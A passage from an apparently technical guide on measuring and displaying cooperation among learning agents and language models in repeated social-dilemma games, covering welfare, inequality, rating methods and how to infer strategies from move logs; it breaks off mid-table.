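A value of 0 means that everyone has the same score. The table applies these measures to the four-agent field:

| Field | Tit for Tat's score | Defector's score | Tit for Tat's cooperation rate | Welfare per round | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Tit for Tat | 90 | – | 100% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 3 Tit for Tat, 1 defector | 69 | 42 | 70% | 2.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 Tit for Tat, 2 defectors | 48 | 38 | 40% | 1.43 | 0.06 |
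| 1 Tit for Tat, 3 defectors | 27 | 34 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 defectors | – | 30 | – | 1.00 | 0 |

Tit for Tat's cooperation rate falls from 100 to 10 percent even though its rule never changes. A low rate may therefore mean either that an agent exploits others or that it is playing mostly against defectors.

The Gini column would be misleading on its own. Inequality falls as defectors take over, because four defectors have equal scores, just as four cooperators do. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) gives an example from a shared, renewable pool of resources. In simulated games, an algorithm trained to divide the pool among the players produced a larger surplus than any of three fixed rules. But two of those rules had lower Gini coefficients, and the coefficient is lowest after welfare has collapsed and nobody gets anything. The screen should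 show inequality next to welfare, at the same size.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes an equality score of 0 as one agent holding everything, but if equality is 1 − G, with G as above, the lowest possible score for N agents is 1/N, or 0.25 for four agents. Scores from groups of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. The formula also fails when payoffs can be negative, as in the Coin Game, or when the total is zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids division by zero by adding a tiny constant to the average in the denominator.

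The practice of reporting several group measures together comes largely from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The paper argues that no single number can track a group whose members' interests partly conflict, and it uses four measures: efficiency (the group's total reward), equality (1 − G), sustainability (the average time at which agents collect rewards) and peace (how many agents are free to act, in a game where they can temporarily remove one another). *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that the shared reward is the only sensible measure in pure team games, so the problem does not arise there.

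Some measures only make sense for certain games. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an experiment with language models that share a resource, also counts how long the resource survives and how often agents take more than the sustainable amount. Neither number applies to a prisoner's dilemma, which has no resource to use up. For games in which agents do unpaid work for the group, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* calculates equality a second time, using the work each agent contributes. In a public goods game, this would show when one member does all the contributing even though the group's scores are nearly equal.

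### Why not to discard the settling-in period

Many experimenters throw away the first part of a run, called the settling-in or burn-in period, before they calculate anything. At the start, an agent's estimates depend on arbitrary initial values and many of its moves are random, so its early payoffs are weak evidence of the strategy it will end up with.

Zawadzki and colleagues recorded only the last 10,000 rounds of each 100,000-round match in their MultiAgent Learning Testbed, an early platform for comparing learning algorithms in two-player repeated games. They ran 72,600 matches. An earlier study that they describe kept the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. Their Q-learner made random moves in fewer than 5 percent of rounds after about round 2,800, and had practically stopped making them by the time recording began. Q-learning had the highest average reward, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1,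 just ahead of a more elaborate algorithm with 0.710. These averages show which algorithm plays best once it has finished learning, but they exclude the rewards it missed while it was still learning.

In the example of the two agents with 2,000 points each, discarding the first 500 rounds turns a tie into a win for the learner, by 3 points a round to 2. It also removes from the record the learner's poor early scores and the moment when it escaped mutual defection.

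The experiment by Perolat and colleagues shows how much can happen in the discarded part. Their agents collected apples, which grow back faster when other apples remain nearby and not at all once an area is bare. For about the first 900 episodes the agents were still clumsy, so apples stayed plentiful and total reward was close to its maximum for the whole run. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the area in every episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Total reward began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

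By the end of this run, the group was efficient and had a healthy supply of apples, with total reward about the same as at the beginning. These results reveal little about what happened in between, but the peace measure provides a clue. The agents had learned to fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps, and with fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

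Discarding early rounds also assumes that the agents settle. Zawadzki and colleagues checked this by comparing each algorithm's moves in the first and second halves of the recorded phase, and the least stable algorithm passed in 87 percent of its runs. But Q-learners like those of Meylahn and Schäfer never settle, however long the settling-in period. A testbed meant to show learning would do better to keep every round, mark on the chart where the operator thinks the agents have settled, and print the averages before and after the mark.

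### One experiment, three kinds of score

None of these measures solves the problem of the field. *CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses it by scoring the same matches in three ways. It compares rules of interaction that might help selfish language models cooperate. The six contestants are models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which is entered twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model is told to maximise its own points.

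The models play four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. They play each game once with no help and then under four families of mechanism:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and again, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and see the last three rounds.
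- **Reputation:** partners change every round. In one variant players see a partner's recent record, and in the other they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a mediator, which picks moves according to who else has done so.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposes a version and the group picks one by approval voting. Every combination of models plays three times, and the whole experiment includes more than 50,000 decisions.

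Every repeated match lasts 15 rounds, and the score is a weighted average in which each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. This gives later rounds the value they would have if the match could end at random after any round, but removes the luck of a short or long match. It also gives the first three rounds about half the total weight. An experimenter who discards the early rounds as a settling-in period gives them no weight, so an agent that needs ten rounds to start cooperating would look poor under the weighted average and excellent once the early rounds are dropped.

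*CoopEval* combines games with different payoffs by rescaling the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. Its first score is the mean payoff over all match-ups, with every model equally common. Its second is the payoff after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a calculation in which agents that score above average take a growing share of the population.

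| Mechanism | Mean payoff | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The reputation rows have no second figure because the calculation needs a fixed payoff for each combination of models. When partners change every round, the payoff for two models depends on whom they met before.

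The means hide large differences between games. When the published payoffs are rescaled for each game, repetition scores about 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. With so much variation across only four games, the gap between repetition and mediation is not firmly established. The gap between contracts and reputation is much better supported. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde, the lead author, warns against using the ranking to judge whole families of mechanism, because the experiment covers only one or two versions of each. Tewolde also suggests that reputation may have done badly partly because the models had no agreed norm for interpreting a partner's history.

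### How a rank changes as the population adapts

The version of replicator dynamics in *CoopEval* updates the share *x*ᵢ of each model according to its average payoff *f*ᵢ against the current population:

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ exp(0.1 *f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ exp(0.1 *f*ⱼ)

For example, suppose half of a large population plays Tit for Tat in the ten-round matches from before, and the other half always defects. Tit for Tat averages (30 + 9)/2 = 19.5 points per match, or 1.95 per round, while the defectors average 1.2 per round. After one step, Tit for Tat's share is 51.9 percent. Its advantage grows as it spreads, and after 1,000 steps it has practically the whole population. However, it would die out if its share started below 1/17, the share at which the two strategies earn the same.

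As in Axelrod's simulated generations, only the mixture of agents changes. The rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition happened because models that cooperate well with one another earned more and crowded out the rest, not because any model became more cooperative. With no mechanism, selection lowers the average from 0.07 to 0.02 because, as Tewolde explains, it removes GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often. Because each combination played only three times, selection may also have favoured some models that were merely lucky.

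An agent's rank can change greatly as the population adapts. *CoopEval* plots one example from the public goods game with contracts. All six models start out equally common, and Qwen3-30B earns the second-highest payoff. Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini with reasoning then lose their shares of the population to the other three models, and Qwen3-30B finishes with the second-lowest payoff. In the average results for the same game, Qwen3-30B falls less, from first place with 1.78 points to third with 1.47.

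The size of the first figure suggests the reason. In this game everyone earns 1.5 points if all contribute, and no outcome has a higher group average, so a player can earn more than 1.5 only at another player's expense. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, and Claude's payoff in this game rose to 1.15 after replicator dynamics. The program Harrington rose and fell in a similar way in Axelrod's simulation.

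The third score, the deviation rating, comes from *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In its setup, each player is a person who chooses an agent to play for them, and a coordinator draws a combination of agents from a known plan. The plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody would gain by ignoring it and always sending the same agent. An agent's rating is the average change in payoff for a person who ignores the plan and always sends that agent. Many plans qualify, so the method finds the strictest one by making the largest of these changes as low as possible, fixing the ratings that this determines, and repeating for the remaining agents. Ratings are never above zero, and those closest to zero are best.

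Deviation ratings are attractive because adding copies of an agent doesn't change them. Suppose someone enters 20 identical defectors against a single Tit for Tat player. If every entry also plays itself, the defectors lead on mean payoff, by 10.2 points to 10.0. They also win under replicator dynamics that start with equal shares for every entry. The deviation ratings are the same as with one defector. This matters for any platform that lets people submit several versions of the same agent, and for *CoopEval*, where two of the six contestants are the same Gemini model with different settings.

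But deviation ratings can miss how much agents gain by cooperating. With Tit for Tat and always defect as the only choices, the strictest plan has both people sending Tit for Tat one time in 17 and both sending always defect the rest of the time. Someone who insisted on Tit for Tat would lose 1 point in 16 cases out of 17, and someone who insisted on always defect would lose 16 points in the remaining case. Either way the average loss is 0.94 points, so both agents get a rating of −0.94, even though Tit for Tat earns 30 points against its own copy and always defect earns 10. They tie because the method rewards stability, and each strategy is a best reply to itself. *CoopEval* converts the ratings to ranks, which average 3.5 for six models whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects. The method is a valuable guard against copies, but it can't replace a measure of welfare.

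### Why Elo ratings fit badly

Someone building a leaderboard may well reach for Elo ratings first, since chess players and many language-model rankings use them. The system predicts player A's result against player B from the difference in their ratings:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results, and B's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. This suits chess, which is zero-sum, but in a social dilemma both players can do well or badly together.

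If the higher score in a match counts as a win, a 30–30 match between cooperators and a 10–10 match between defectors are both draws. In the field of three Tit for Tat players and one defector, Elo would rank the defector first because it wins all three of its matches, although it scores 42 points in total and the others score 69 each.

Elo ratings can be unreliable even for the competitive games they were designed for. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) considers Elo suitable only for highly transitive games, where if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which one agent wins most of its games against both rivals but gets the same rating as one of them. Copies also distort the ratings. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation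 of Large Language Models* that Elo-based rankings of language models can reinforce biases in the data for this reason.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 used Elo as its main ranking for language-model agents in social dilemmas. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explain that raw scores from different scenarios were not comparable because the settings were randomised. They acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise and can be unstable when agents are closely matched, and they also ran three voting-based methods. The same three agents ranked highest under all four methods.

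That agreement is reassuring, and the contest's design avoided the worst of the problem. The organisers scored agents on how well they took up opportunities for mutual gain, at first mostly with partners the organisers had written. An agent could beat a rival on this score without exploiting it. Smith and colleagues also rescaled the raw scores by each scenario's lowest and highest possible values, which makes scores comparable across scenarios and keeps the size of the differences. A testbed with known payoff tables can do the same, so it has little need for Elo.

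### What to put on the default display

A sensible main screen for a run with learning agents has one row per agent, showing its cumulative score, its average score over a recent window, and its cooperation rate over the same window. Sorting by cumulative score penalizes an agent for mistakes it made while learning, and the windowed average shows who is ahead now. If prizes depend on the sorting, entrants will aim for whichever column decides it, so the operator should choose that column before the run and keep it fixed.

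The scoreboard should show two numbers for the whole group above the rows. One is welfare, rescaled as in *CoopEval* so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means universal cooperation. The field of three Tit for Tat players and one defector would score 0.54, and the field with three defectors would score 0.04. The other is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* tracks similar measures over time: cooperation, average resources and inequality. The display should also list the agents currently in the field, because readers need that list to interpret the numbers.

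Regret and disappointment can go on each agent's page, since they need an explanation and depend on the opponent. Population return and exploitability measure an agent against opponents chosen for the purpose, so they fit better with the comparison to baseline strategies.

Replicator dynamics and deviation ratings can't be calculated live, because both need a complete table of what every agent earns against every other, and the agents must not change while the platform fills it in. The operator has to save frozen copies of the agents at intervals and have them play one another outside the main run. Ten agents make 55 pairings, counting each agent against its own copy. Q-learners can play all of these in moments, but with language models every pairing costs money, so the operator may only be able to afford a few tables per run.

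## Working out an agent's strategy from its moves

An operator with access to a Q-learner's table can read the agent's strategy from it. Neural networks and language models have no such table, and entrants may keep their source code private. The log of moves is always available, so a display of changing strategies usually has to start from it.

### Five probabilities

A memory-one strategy depends only on the two players' last moves. Five numbers describe it completely: the probability of cooperating in the opening round, and the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. The first letter is the agent's own move, so CD means that the agent cooperated and its opponent defected. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) gives the last four numbers for most of the strategies in this table:

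| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | *x* | 1 | *x* |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the generous version, *x* is the chance of cooperating after the opponent defects. Joss, a program that traded defections with Tit for Tat in Axelrod's first tournament, has the values 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0 after the opening.

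Some strategies depend on more than the previous round. A rule that waits for two defections in a row needs two rounds of memory, and Downing used its whole history with an opponent. For people, at least, considering only the previous round loses little predictive accuracy. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assumed that after the first round of a match, play depends only on the outcome of the round before. Their model predicted cooperation in new experimental data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret.

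To estimate the four conditional probabilities, the platform looks at a window of recent rounds, say the last 200. It counts how often each situation came up (*n*) and how often the agent cooperated in the next round (*k*). The estimate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The precision of the estimate depends on *n*, the number of times the state occurs, rather than the length of the window. Suppose CD occurs four times in 200 rounds and the agent cooperates after two of them. The estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25/4) = 0.25. The 95 percent Wilson interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from 0.15 to 0.85. This is consistent with anything from a harsh retaliator to a very forgiving agent. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 occurrences of CD, or 5,000 rounds at this rate.

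The standard error formula also fails when the estimate is 0 or 1. If the agent cooperates after all four occurrences of CD, the estimate is 1 and the standard error is zero, which suggests certainty. But an agent that cooperates after CD with probability 0.47 would produce the same four moves about one time in twenty.

A longer window reduces the error but mixes old behaviour with new. If an agent changes from Tit for Tat to win-stay-lose-shift and the window covers equal stretches of both, its estimated probability of cooperating after DD may be 0.5, although it never cooperated with that probability under either strategy. The platform could instead use the last 50 occurrences of each situation, which keeps the errors similar across situations, but the estimate for CD might then rest on moves made 2,500 rounds ago. Either way, the display should show *n* and the age of the data next to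 each probability.

Some researchers reduce the four numbers to one. *SODE* measures how strongly a language model reacts to betrayal by subtracting its probability of cooperating after CD from its probability after CC. The difference is useful for ranking models, but it can't identify a strategy, because Tit for Tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all score 1, and always cooperate and always defect both score 0.

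The log can also include moves the agent didn't choose. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection whenever it can't extract a valid move from the model's reply after one retry, which keeps every match complete. But if a model played Tit for Tat and 5 percent of its replies were unreadable, its estimated probability of cooperating after CC would be about 0.95, and it would look like a version of Joss that defects less often. The platform should mark such moves and leave them out of the count.

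### When different strategies leave the same record

Two Tit for Tat players cooperate in all 200 rounds of a match, and so do two unconditional cooperators, two grim-trigger players or two win-stay-lose-shift players, so all four logs are identical. They give an excellent estimate of how an agent plays after CC, but contain no observations of how it plays after CD, DC or DD, where the strategies differ. Mutual defection also hides differences between strategies, since a Tit for Tat player stuck in it makes the same moves as an agent that always defects.

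The more successfully agents cooperate, the less an observer can learn about the strategies that sustain their cooperation, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) measured this problem in a laboratory experiment with 234 people. Most of them played seven matches against the language model GPT-5.2, with a continuation probability of 0.8, and the rest played one another. Until somebody defects, five of the six strategies considered predict the same move, so only rounds after a defection help to separate them. Without communication, 46.5 percent of rounds were informative in this way. When people could chat with the model before each match, cooperation rose and the share fell to 15.8 percent.

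*Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes an experiment in which participants built models of strategies from records of play. When a record fitted several strategies equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes. Viewers of a live display may make the same inference from a long run of cooperation, so the label should list every strategy that fits the data or read "undetermined".

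### Noise, probes and frozen copies

One remedy is noise, a small chance that an intended move is flipped. In a fixed strategy, noise shifts every probability of 0 or 1 slightly, so that it lies strictly between the two. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* notes that when every probability in both strategies lies strictly between 0 and 1, each of the four situations keeps recurring and has a well-defined long-run share.

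Adding noise to reveal agents' strategies also changes which strategies do well, and learning agents will adapt to that. Between two Tit for Tat players, an accidental defection starts a feud like the one with Joss, which only another accident can end. Over a long enough match, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points instead of 3, however small the noise. Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation within two rounds.

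Noise also biases the estimates unless the log records the intended move as well as the one carried out. If each move is flipped with probability *e*, a true cooperation probability *p* appears as *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. With 5 percent noise, Tit for Tat's zero probability of cooperating after a defection appears as 0.05, which could be mistaken for slight generosity.

A planted probe is an opponent designed to create the missing situations. The simplest one cooperates or defects at random with equal probability. In 200 rounds against Tit for Tat, it produces each situation about 50 times, so no standard error exceeds about 0.07. Against an unconditional cooperator, it produces only CC and CD, because the agent never defects. The probabilities for DC and DD remain unknown, but they affect play only if there is noise.

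Learning agents also learn from their matches against probes. The best reply to a random opponent is to defect in every round, so frequent random probes reward defection. Other planted opponents can encourage cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, whether agents cooperated or settled into mutual defection depended on whether the training field included fixed strategies. Agents also earn points in matches against probes, and the operator has to decide whether to count them.

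The least intrusive remedy is to play the probes only against a frozen copy of the agent, outside the run. This works well for a Q-learner or a neural network, although the copy may reveal habits that no longer matter. If two agents have cooperated for millions of rounds with almost no exploration, their responses to DD may date from early in training and would change quickly if DD recurred. With a language model, the copy has to include the history in the prompt. The probe's first odd move then enters that history, so a long test no longer measures the agent as it was when copied. Many short tests from the same saved prompt are better, but they cost more.

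Testbeds should use frozen copies of the agent by default and add noise to a run only when it is part of the research question. The log of the main run is still useful because only it shows which parts of a strategy the agent actually uses.

### Strategy frequency estimation

Counting treats the four situations separately. Experimental economists usually do the reverse, starting from a list of whole strategies and asking how common each is in a group of players. Their standard tool, the strategy frequency estimation method, works as follows:

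1. Choose a list of candidate strategies.
2. Run each candidate through a player's actual history, and count the rounds in which its prescribed move matches what the player did.
3. Assume that a player who follows a candidate makes the wrong move with a small probability γ, called the tremble rate. With *m* matches and *u* mismatches, the probability of the player's moves under that candidate is (1 − γ)^*m* × γ^*u*.
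4. Find the tremble rate and the shares of the candidates that make all the players' moves together most likely.

In symbols, if π_k is the share of candidate *k* and P_i(k) is the probability from step 3 for player *i*, the last step maximises

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ π_k P_i(k) ).

Suppose Tit for Tat correctly predicts 19 of a player's 20 moves and grim trigger predicts 15. With a tremble rate of 0.1, each extra match multiplies a strategy's likelihood relative to the other's by nine. Tit for Tat has four more matches, so the moves are 9⁴ = 6,561 times as probable under Tit for Tat as under grim trigger. Rounds in which both strategies predict the same move don't affect this ratio. If the player and its opponent never defect, the ratio stays at 1, so the method doesn't solve the identification problem.

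In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people specify their strategies outright, then checked whether statistical methods could recover those strategies from the round-by-round choices. The methods worked fairly well, but only under certain conditions. Most of the strategies people chose were always defect, Tit for Tat or grim trigger.

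Anwar and Georgalos applied the method to GPT-5.2 with six candidates. The table gives the model's estimated shares for the three largest, and the percentage of rounds that could help to tell the candidates apart:

| | No chat | Chat before each match | Chat before each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 90.3% | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| Grim trigger | 7.5% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5.0% | 23.3% |
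| Informative rounds | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

The model seems to play grim trigger much more often when it chats only once, before the match. It opened with cooperation in about nine out of ten matches or more under all three conditions, and Anwar and Georgalos attribute the apparent shifts to the different histories that its human partners created, rather than to a real change in its strategy. This is plausible with so few informative rounds, but the model may also sometimes have been following a grim-trigger rule that it had just agreed to in the chat. When chat came only before the match, 10.4 percent of statements by people and the model together set out such a rule, compared with 0.9 percent when they could chat before every round. Replaying the saved conversations to fresh copies of the model, followed by a scripted defection, would separate the two explanations.

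The method's other weakness is its list of candidate strategies. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared people with pairs of Q-learners in twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma. They trained each pair until neither agent had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until the pair had played a billion rounds. They then switched learning off and recorded another 1,000 rounds, repeating the whole process 1,000 times per setting. For agents with a one-round memory, the researchers could read the strategy directly from the table of Q-values.

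In the four versions that most favoured cooperation, Tit for Tat and grim trigger made up 83 to 95 percent of the human strategies. The Q-learners hardly ever learned grim trigger. Many learned win-stay-lose-shift, and many others learned what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents using this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human strategies were enough to describe the Q-learners.

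A list of strategies taken from human experiments can leave out the one an agent uses. If an agent alternates by always defecting after CC and always cooperating after DD, Always Cooperate and Always Defect each match half of its moves, and Tit for Tat matches none after the opening. The method would still report shares for the candidates, with a tremble rate near one half. A high tremble rate is therefore a warning that the right strategy is missing from the list. Counting the agent's moves after CC and after DD reveals this strategy immediately.

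Kasberger and colleagues also tested the frequency method on agents whose strategies they had already read from the tables, and the results were consistent. They then used it for agents with two or three rounds of memory, which have too many possible strategies to sort by hand. But they studied only agents that had finished learning and deliberately left out how the agents learned. A testbed can track strategies during learning by repeating the calculation on successive windows, assuming the strategy stays roughly constant within each one.

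### Fingerprints

A fingerprint describes an agent by how it fares against a whole family of probes, so it needs no list of candidates and no assumption about memory. The best-known version, by Ashlock and Kim, uses a disturbed form of Tit for Tat as the probe. *The parametrized probabilistic finite-state transducer probe game player fingerprint model* (2014) restates the definition. In each round the probe cooperates with probability *x*, defects with probability *y*, and otherwise does what Tit for Tat would do. The fingerprint is the agent's expected score for every pair of values *x* and *y*, which one can draw as a shaded map. (When *x* and *y* add up to more than 1, a second formula extends the map, using the reverse of Tit for Tat.)

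Three points on the map are enough to show how it works. These are average points per round over a very long match, with the standard payoffs:

| Agent | *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.3 | *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.70 | 2.10 | 2.70 |
| Always defect | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.25 | 1.89 | 2.61 |

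Tit for Tat and win-stay-lose-shift earn the same score at the first point, and wherever else *x* equals *y*, but different scores at the other two points. A single probe can therefore miss a difference that the map shows. Some of the gaps are small, however. At the third point, always cooperate and Tit for Tat differ by 0.01 points per round, which no test of reasonable length would detect.

Fingerprints suit frozen copies of an agent, because the agent has to play many long matches without changing. The fingerprints of some strategies contain jumps, where a tiny change in the probe can change the score abruptly. One example is Majority, which bases its moves on what its opponent has done most often. Near a jump, two maps of the same agent may look different even though its strategy is the same.

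*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) presents a simpler map for Mixtral, an early open-weight language model. It shows how often the model defects against opponents that defect at random at different set rates. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model defected about 20 percent of the time in one group of results and about 80 percent in the other. If the groups were equal in size, the mean would be 50 percent, which describes neither group, so the platform should plot individual matches as well as the mean.

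This simpler map can't distinguish win-stay-lose-shift from an agent that tosses a coin. The paper uses win-stay-lose-shift as a baseline and observes that it alternates against an opponent that always defects, and so defects half the time. It also ends up defecting half the time against any opponent that defects at random at a nonzero rate, so both agents produce the same flat line. Ashlock and Kim's probe avoids this problem because it responds to what the agent does.

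### Following groups of strategies over time

When there are too many agents to read a map for each, clustering can sort them into a few groups. At regular intervals, the platform describes every agent by a list of numbers, such as its four conditional probabilities or its scores against a fixed set of probes. It then calculates the distance between each pair of lists and groups agents whose lists are close together. A chart of each group's size over time shows when the population moves from one way of playing to another. Heller and Tubul (2023), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, applied a clustering algorithm to human play and found that a few simple strategies describe most players. Researchers who start from a list of candidate strategies have found the same.

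Fixed strategies help make such a chart readable. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), language models play against a set of fixed strategies, so every model faces the same kind of opponent. These strategies also serve as reference points on a map that places agents with similar behaviour close together. A cluster far from all of them, unlike one near Tit for Tat, needs further explanation. Agents playing win-shift-lose-shift would have formed such a cluster.

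The result depends heavily on how the platform measures distance. Ignoring the opening move, grim trigger differs from Tit for Tat in one of the four probabilities, and from always defect in another. A simple distance places it midway between them, even though it plays just like Tit for Tat against a steady cooperator. Weighting each probability by how often its situation occurs in the run would fix this example, but all strategies that cooperate after CC would then merge once everyone cooperates, which is the identification problem again. It's safer to cluster the frozen copies by how they play against probes, using the same probes throughout the run so that an agent's position on the map changes only when the agent does.

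### Why a group's cooperation rate hides its strategies

A curve of the group's cooperation rate takes much less work to produce than any of this, but it doesn't show which strategies the agents are using. A rate of 50 percent fits a population in which half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, one in which every agent chooses at random with equal probability, and one in which every pair plays win-shift-lose-shift.

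In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier large experiment with language models in place of people. Each player occupied a position on a network and chose one move per round to play against all its neighbours. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. A player earned 7 points from a neighbour when both cooperated, 10 when it alone defected, and nothing otherwise. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

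Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different levels on the lattice. For the rest of the study, the researchers used the model that came closest to the human curve, a version of Llama 4. As with people, its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the type of network made little difference. Its average level was somewhat low, at 29 percent on the lattice compared with 37 percent for people.

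The model matched individual players much less closely than it matched the curve. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for the model's agents, so the human group included fairly selfish and fairly generous players, while the agents were nearly interchangeable. The difference was small on the second network (0.158 for people and 0.148 for agents), where agents had different numbers of neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also considered a population in which everyone cooperates at random at the human average rate. On the second network, this crude population matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than the language model did.

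They then compared the decision rules using a network version of the conditional probabilities, which measures how likely a player is to cooperate given its own last move and the share of its neighbours who cooperated. On the lattice, the model's probabilities after a cooperative move were typically off by about 0.40. After a defection, the model's probability of cooperating changed in the wrong direction as the share of cooperating neighbours rose. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the first error to about 0.26.

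The group curve fits well partly because the researchers chose the model that fit it best out of nine. This makes the result more useful as a warning for a testbed, because tuning agents until the cooperation curve looks right provides very little evidence that their strategies are correct.

### Stated reasons as evidence

Language models can be asked why they made a move, and most will also write out their reasoning beforehand. This text may help with the identification problem if it matches what drives the model's choices. For example, a model that has cooperated for 200 rounds may write that it would retaliate against a defection, which can't be seen from its moves. *CoopEval* codes the justifications in the models' reasoning and finds that self-interest is at least part of the justification for most decisions.

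Anwar and Georgalos sorted the chat messages in their experiment by the strategy announced and compared each with the moves that followed. After someone announced Tit for Tat before a match, 95.9 percent of first moves were consistent with it. This is weak evidence that speakers followed the strategy, because Tit for Tat opens with cooperation, so they only had to cooperate once, which GPT-5.2 nearly always did anyway. Whether speakers punish defection after threatening to do so is a harder test. In the matches with chat before every round, partners defected after such a threat 108 times, and the speaker carried out the threat in half of those cases. That figure combines people and the model, so it doesn't show how often each followed through.

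A player's failure to mention a strategy is also poor evidence that the player isn't using it. When people chatted with other people, only 3 percent of their messages contained a recognisable rule and none described Tit for Tat, yet the frequency method assigned Tit for Tat to 40 percent of the players.

An agent's explanations can also change while its play stays the same. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares two excerpts of reasoning from Llama 4 Scout in the traveler's dilemma. When the model saw the last two rounds, it weighed the gain from undercutting against the risk of immediate retaliation. When it saw 80 rounds, it summarised the whole pattern and mentioned Tit for Tat as a possible strategy. Cooperation was stable in both cases. Two excerpts are weak evidence, but someone who read only the reasoning would have reported a change of strategy.

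It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning influences the move or only rationalises a move already chosen. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) investigated this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, using a reasoning model that is small and old by now, a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents: always cooperate, always defect, random, Tit for Tat and grim trigger. It was shown the last ten rounds but was not told which opponent it faced.

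The experimenters cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about its next move. They recorded the probability of each answer. This table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
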